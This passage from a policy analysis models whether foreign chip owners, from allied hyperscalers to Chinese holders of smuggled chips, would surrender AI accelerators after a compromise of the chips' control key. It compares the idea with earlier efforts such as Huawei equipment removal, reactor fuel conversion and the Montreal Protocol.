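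Diplomacy matters most where American law can't reach. A host government can let inspectors in, stop chips from leaving through its ports and order owners to cooperate. It may want something in return, such as a share of control over the new root key or a promise that the United States won't use the key to shut down the country's data centres.

### Four owners

The table applies the participation condition to a two-year-old GB300-class chip during a shortage, with the same rents and $40,000 payment as the domestic scheme. All the results are inferences, and the strategic values, future orders and chances of detection are assumptions.

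| Owner | Payment | Access to a new chip | Expected penalty | Value of keeping the old chip, plus switching cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hyperscaler in an allied country | $40,000 | $46,000 | $200,000 | $126,000 | +$160,000 |
| State-backed Gulf buyer | $40,000 | $46,000 | $124,000 | $156,000 | +$54,000 |
| Independent neocloud in Southeast Asia | $40,000 | $46,000 | $46,000 | $130,000 | +$2,000 |
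| Chinese holder of smuggled chips | $8,000 | $0 | $0 | $180,000 | −$172,000 |

An American hyperscaler with a site in Germany, for example, would almost certainly comply. It would lose about four weeks of computing and get newer machines with a longer life. It couldn't hide a large data centre, and Congress could make its American parent pay the $200,000 penalty for chips abroad. Even without that penalty, the threat of losing one future chip for each old one would be just enough. The German government might want to supervise the work but would have little reason to prevent it.

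The Gulf buyer has future chip purchases at stake as well as rent. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. The table assumes that such a buyer would value freedom from American control at $30,000 a chip, plans to buy three new chips for each old one, and faces a 90% chance that the United States would notice a refusal. On those assumptions the buyer would cooperate even without the $40,000, because its next order matters more to it than keeping the old chips.

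That could change quickly. If the buyer had no plans to expand, or could get enough chips from China, the expected penalty would disappear and the balance would be −$70,000. The buyer would probably also bargain before agreeing, and might insist on destroying the old chips at home and sharing control of the new key. Paying a rich foreign state for its chips would be unpopular with American taxpayers, so a place in the queue may be the better offer.

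The Southeast Asian neocloud is close to indifferent between giving up its chips and keeping them. It gains a new rack and keeps its relationship with Nvidia, but it may have a loan to renegotiate and fewer staff to manage the change. The table assumes switching costs of $10,000 a chip, plans for two new chips per old one and a 50% chance of detection. If that chance fell to 40%, the neocloud would do better to keep its chips. So the money, Fleet Intelligence records and a host government willing to inspect would make the most difference here.

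A company planning to leave the business would care little about future chips and might even sell its old ones to a smuggler. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that rate, a new chip from a $5 million rack would sell for $104,000 to $139,000. A used one sold for half as much would still bring in more than the $40,000 payment.

The Chinese holder gains almost nothing by cooperating. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, American inspectors can't enter the holder's building, and Nvidia couldn't legally supply a GB300 in exchange. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the United States decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the older H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. An H200 has well under half the computing capacity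 of a B300, and offering one to smugglers as a replacement would still reward them. The stolen key might also make the old chip more useful by letting the holder remove any limits the mechanism had placed on it.

In a normal market, the hyperscaler's result would change less than the table might suggest, and the results for the neocloud and the Gulf buyer would change more. The old chip would be worth only $48,000 to an ordinary owner, but the threat to withhold new chips would lose most of its effect. The neocloud would then want somewhat more than $50,000 to give up a chip. The Gulf buyer would want about $80,000, because its place in the queue for new chips would no longer influence its decision.

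### China's objections

The Chinese government would probably discourage holders from taking part, even if some wanted to. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. China later restricted imports of the H20, perhaps partly to help its own chipmakers.

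Announcing a root key compromise would make these suspicions worse if it revealed that the chips did contain a means of control. Chinese owners would also have to worry about hostile firmware, but they could disconnect their machines from the internet, or replace them with Chinese chips, without giving anything to the United States.

Chinese companies would also take a legal risk by cooperating. China has laws against helping foreign governments enforce sanctions on Chinese companies, and in May 2025 its commerce ministry warned that these laws could apply to anyone who carried out American restrictions on Huawei's AI chips. A joint arrangement, with each country holding part of the new key, might meet some of these objections, but it would need more trust than the two governments have in December 2026.

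### Have other countries given up equipment at American request?

The removal of Huawei equipment in Europe is a test of whether allies act quickly on an American warning. In Britain, American control over supplies achieved more than persuasion. After a long American campaign, the government still decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks. It reversed the decision in July, after new US sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it needed, and told operators to remove the equipment by the end of 2027. The government expected the change to cost up to £2 billion and did not compensate the operators.

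Other European countries moved more slowly. By June 2023 only ten of the EU's 27 members had used their powers to restrict Huawei or ZTE. In 2024 Germany's operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the software that manages the rest of the network, and they can keep many of the antennas.

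In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would make removal compulsory across the EU. Mobile operators would have 36 months to phase out key components from high-risk suppliers after the Commission published a list of those suppliers. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal. Even if they approved it unchanged, the equipment could stay in use until about 2030, a decade after the EU first advised its members to limit such suppliers.

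This supports the prediction that companies obey a clear order from their own government, with or without payment, but it casts doubt on any schedule that requires a dozen governments to issue such orders within 24 weeks. American hyperscalers could act at once because their parent companies are in the United States. A French or Dutch cloud provider might wait for its own government to decide.

Research reactors offer a more encouraging comparison. From the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union supplied many countries with reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in nuclear weapons. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert these reactors to safer fuel, and it later began to bring the highly enriched uranium back. It has since helped to convert or close more than 100 reactors and isotope plants and to remove or dispose of about seven tonnes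 of nuclear material, enough for hundreds of weapons.

The methods resembled a trade-in, with owners receiving fuel that would keep their reactors running. A 1992 US law allowed exports of highly enriched uranium only to reactors whose operators had agreed to switch fuels once a suitable alternative existed. The United States charged richer countries a fee to take back their spent fuel and covered the costs for poorer ones. Ukraine gave up its last highly enriched uranium in 2012 in return for replacement fuel and help with a new research facility in Kharkiv.

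Some countries refused or changed their minds. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, then suspended the deal the next year after the United States imposed sanctions over its treatment of the opposition. South Africa converted its reactor but kept roughly 220 kg of weapons-usable uranium. Even in Germany, an American ally, a research reactor near Munich opened in 2004 with highly enriched fuel and missed deadlines in 2010 and 2018 to switch to less enriched fuel.

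The Gulf prediction fits this record fairly well, since governments that depended on the supplier usually cooperated but asked for something in return. The timing doesn't fit, though. A reactor programme could wait years for the last few sites because the fuel stayed under guard and nobody earned rent from it, whereas accelerators would keep making money for their owners throughout the negotiations.

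Almost every country, including China, joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, uses money from richer countries to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. The Fund has approved several billion dollars of spending, including $150 million to close China's factories for CFCs, a family of refrigerants. The treaty also barred its members from trading in the chemicals with countries outside it.

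Under the Montreal Protocol, payments and trade restrictions worked together, as they would in a chip scheme. But the treaty mostly stopped new production and let people keep their existing refrigerators, which is much easier than collecting working equipment. China also had its own reasons to protect the ozone layer, and it would see far less benefit in restoring American control over AI chips.

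The treaty didn't end cheating either. Montzka and colleagues (2018) found from air measurements that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen since 2012. Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced 40–60% of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted. Scientists could detect the gas from hundreds of miles away, but they have no comparable way to find a few thousand accelerators.

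### What if some owners refuse?

Suppose owners in the United States and American hyperscalers abroad give up 98% of their chips, other owners abroad give up 75%, and holders of smuggled chips give up none.

| Holder | Chips | Share surrendered | Chips left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners in the United States | 340,000 | 98% | 7,000 |
| American hyperscalers abroad | 60,000 | 98% | 1,000 |
| Foreign clouds and state-backed buyers | 75,000 | 75% | 19,000 |
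| Holders of smuggled chips in China | 25,000 | 0% | 25,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 90% | 52,000 |

If the authority paid $40,000 a chip, it would spend about $18 billion, and the equivalent of 130,000 H100s would remain in use. Foreign owners and Chinese holders would have about 85% of that capacity.

Whether that is a good result depends on which chips are dangerous. If every chip is equally risky, removing 90% of them removes 90% of the danger. But if a chip held by a foreign cloud provider is three times as risky as one held by an American company, and a smuggled chip is ten times as risky, the same scheme removes only 64% of the danger. If a smuggled chip is 30 times as risky, the scheme removes only 41%, at the same cost to the authority.

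If owners in China refuse to give up their chips, the case for replacing chips in Virginia is weaker, but how much weaker depends on what the mechanism did before the theft. If it only reported a chip's location, most smuggled chips had already escaped its control, and the theft changed little for them. If the chips needed regular licences, the mechanism could have stopped the smuggled ones, but the theft has removed that control and no buyback would restore it. Replacing chips elsewhere would still restore control over large data centres that the authority can reach, and the new chips would be harder to misuse if somebody smuggled them later.

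An authority whose only aim was to keep computing power from China should be reluctant to spend $18 billion on chips that are mostly in American hands. It could achieve more by inspecting weakly supervised sites in Southeast Asia and stopping further shipments. An authority that wanted to verify what the largest AI developers were doing could go ahead without China, because each large site it brought back under control would be useful in itself.

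Inspectors should count the chips held by small foreign clouds first, if host governments allow it. News of a compromise would make the old chips more attractive to smugglers, and these clouds would have both the opportunity and a reason to sell. If owners moved 10,000 more chips to China before the count, the smuggled part of the fleet would grow by 40%.

The chips left behind would make up about 0.2% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2026 and, if capacity kept tripling each year, less than 0.1% a year later. But they would be just as powerful as before if anyone managed to bring them together.
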